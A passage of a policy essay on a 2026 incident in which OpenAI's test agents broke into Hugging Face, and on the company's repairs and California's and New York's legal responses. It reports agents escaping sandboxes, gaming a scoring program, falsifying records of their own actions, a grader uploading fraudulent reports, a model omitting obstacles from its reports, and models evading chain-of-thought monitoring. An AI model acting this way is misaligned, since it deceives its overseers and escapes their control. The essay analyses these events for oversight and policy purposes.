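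Outsiders sometimes disclosed incidents before the company did. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The complaint has not been tested in court, and the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. In the cases described publicly, people could still stop the agents, so these were not losses of control in the catastrophic sense.

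The condition that failed most clearly is therefore noticing errors. This should worry Toner and Buterin as much as anyone, because buffers and defences don't help against errors that nobody notices.

### What the agents wanted

People had an explanation within days, but it was partly wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, later read about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. They found that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem in the test, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked, so that their answers would pass as honestly earned.

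If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough, but agents that try to deceive whoever marks their work need different training. OpenAI's own investigation also pointed to training. Axios reports that in some training runs, models had received rewards after exploiting parts of their environment that they were not meant to touch, which can teach them to do it again.

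OpenAI also found that the agents behaved worst when a problem might be impossible and they had a lot of time to work on it. OpenAI published its fuller explanation 36 days after its first public one, which is quick for an accident investigation, but the account was still incomplete. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to study only July 7 to 13, and its own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

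### The repair and the September escape

OpenAI made substantial repairs. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Staff would have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false, and were otherwise expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

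On September 20, two months after OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The damage was slight compared with July. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but took two more hours to stop the run. If that is right, detection time had fallen from about a week to minutes, but staff were slower to stop the run than the August rules envisaged.

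A defender of adaptation can say that OpenAI learned from this episode, since the next known escape from training was smaller and the company caught it sooner. A critic can reply that OpenAI had two months and every reason to prevent a repetition, and still let a model reach the internet.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models again. The Insider, citing NBC News, reported that the company decided this on September 25, hours after disclosing unwanted behaviour by agents on US government websites. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start on September 20. The company may have stopped some work immediately and more later.

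During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before restarting training on October 1. It announced the restart three weeks later. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses in the company's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

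On October 6, five days after the restart, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI found and disclosed this within about ten days, much faster than the June incidents.

### A new model and an old problem

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of correction before harm. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. No law required the company to give up the planned release.

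Its replacement went on sale less than two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to the safety document OpenAI published with it, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work, so the company does not seem to have fully solved the problem.

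The same document says GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's August repairs depend heavily on reading that reasoning. A monitor that catches today's model may therefore miss its successor, and the company would have to repair the same defence with each release. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. He accepts that the monitors can still catch particular attempts for now, because they also examine what the agents do.

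The repairs partly worked, but it is too early to say whether they will last. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it might have to pause again.

### Help from outside the company

Many different organizations found the errors, which is a strong point in favor of decentralization. Hugging Face stopped the July attack, Reuters uncovered the wiki incident, and METR and Redwood corrected the account of the agents' motives. The research group Transluce found uncontrolled agent activity on federal and state government websites, though some of it may not have come from OpenAI. A single inspectorate might have missed several of these. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta also announced that their own models had broken into real systems during tests.

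Open models helped as well. When Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the staff used their own open-source models instead. This is a good argument against rules that would limit defenders to the products a few companies choose to sell, although it doesn't show that the most capable models should be open.

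Yet only OpenAI could stop the runs, and outside investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The company has since started a pilot that gives Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI disclosed that a mistake at Irregular, a firm that tests its models, had let the models reach the internet.

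An advocate of control could reasonably ask for a public authority that can demand records and stop a dangerous run. A dynamist could accept the power to demand records, since records make criticism better informed. The power to stop a run is harder to accept in general, but the two hours that California alleges are a fair reason to allow it in an emergency.

### What the laws learned

Legislators also learn by trial and error, and California's first attempt failed. The legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety tests and liability for developers of expensive models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it focused on the largest models even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53,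 the transparency law, followed much of that advice. Newsom signed it a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

In one sense the process worked well, because critics exposed the weaknesses of SB 1047 and legislators then wrote a bill that could pass. But legislators were learning from debate, since no serious AI accident had yet occurred. They also gave up some provisions that would have been useful in July 2026. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and to report within 72 hours any incident in which a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

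SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and most of its categories of reportable incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these. One remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions to fool a scoring program, but a lawyer could argue that the risk was not catastrophic, or that the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour applies. The law is meant to make people notice errors, yet it may have left disclosure of the year's most important one voluntary.

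California has instead sued OpenAI under older, more general law. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses it of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also alleges that it obstructed his investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

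The suit is a normal policy response in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, since it uses an existing law and a court and requires no emergency powers. It also fits Howard's preference for regulating what people do with AI, though here the conduct is a company's own testing. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, and it also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, far less than the investigation probably cost. A court could count many more violations, but an order to change the testing would probably matter more than the money.

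New York tried another version with the RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, though it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it was not yet in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. State lawmakers continued to work on AI in 2026, with SB 315 in Illinois and the two audit laws in California.

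States that try different rules come close to what Postrel means by competing frameworks, and a state that chooses badly can copy a neighbour. Congress could end this experiment by overriding state laws, as a proposal in a defence bill would have done for laws on the risks of AI. In November 2025, the California Attorney General's Office announced that a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed the proposal. The nearest national substitute for state laws is an unenforceable agreement that leading AI companies made with the White House in September 2026.

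| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 | 12 months |
| From the signing of SB 53 to its start | 3 months |
| From the passage of the RAISE Act to its start | About 18 months |
| From Hugging Face's disclosure to Newsom's executive order | 9 weeks |
| From the disclosure to his experts' proposals | 4 months |
| From the disclosure to a new California law, on the usual calendar | About 18 months |

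The response to the break-in shows that governments can learn from an AI error. Newsom cited rogue agents in his September order, and his experts proposed stronger rules two months later. But a bill that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, the rate Anthropic estimated in June, it would grow about twentyfold between the break-in and that date, and the law would govern systems very different from the ones that prompted it.

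California can move faster by passing an urgency bill, which needs two-thirds of each house and takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. That might cut the delay to less than a year. But new legislation could not have helped in the eleven days between the June alert and the start of the attack. Only OpenAI's own staff, or an official with existing authority to stop the test, could have acted in time.
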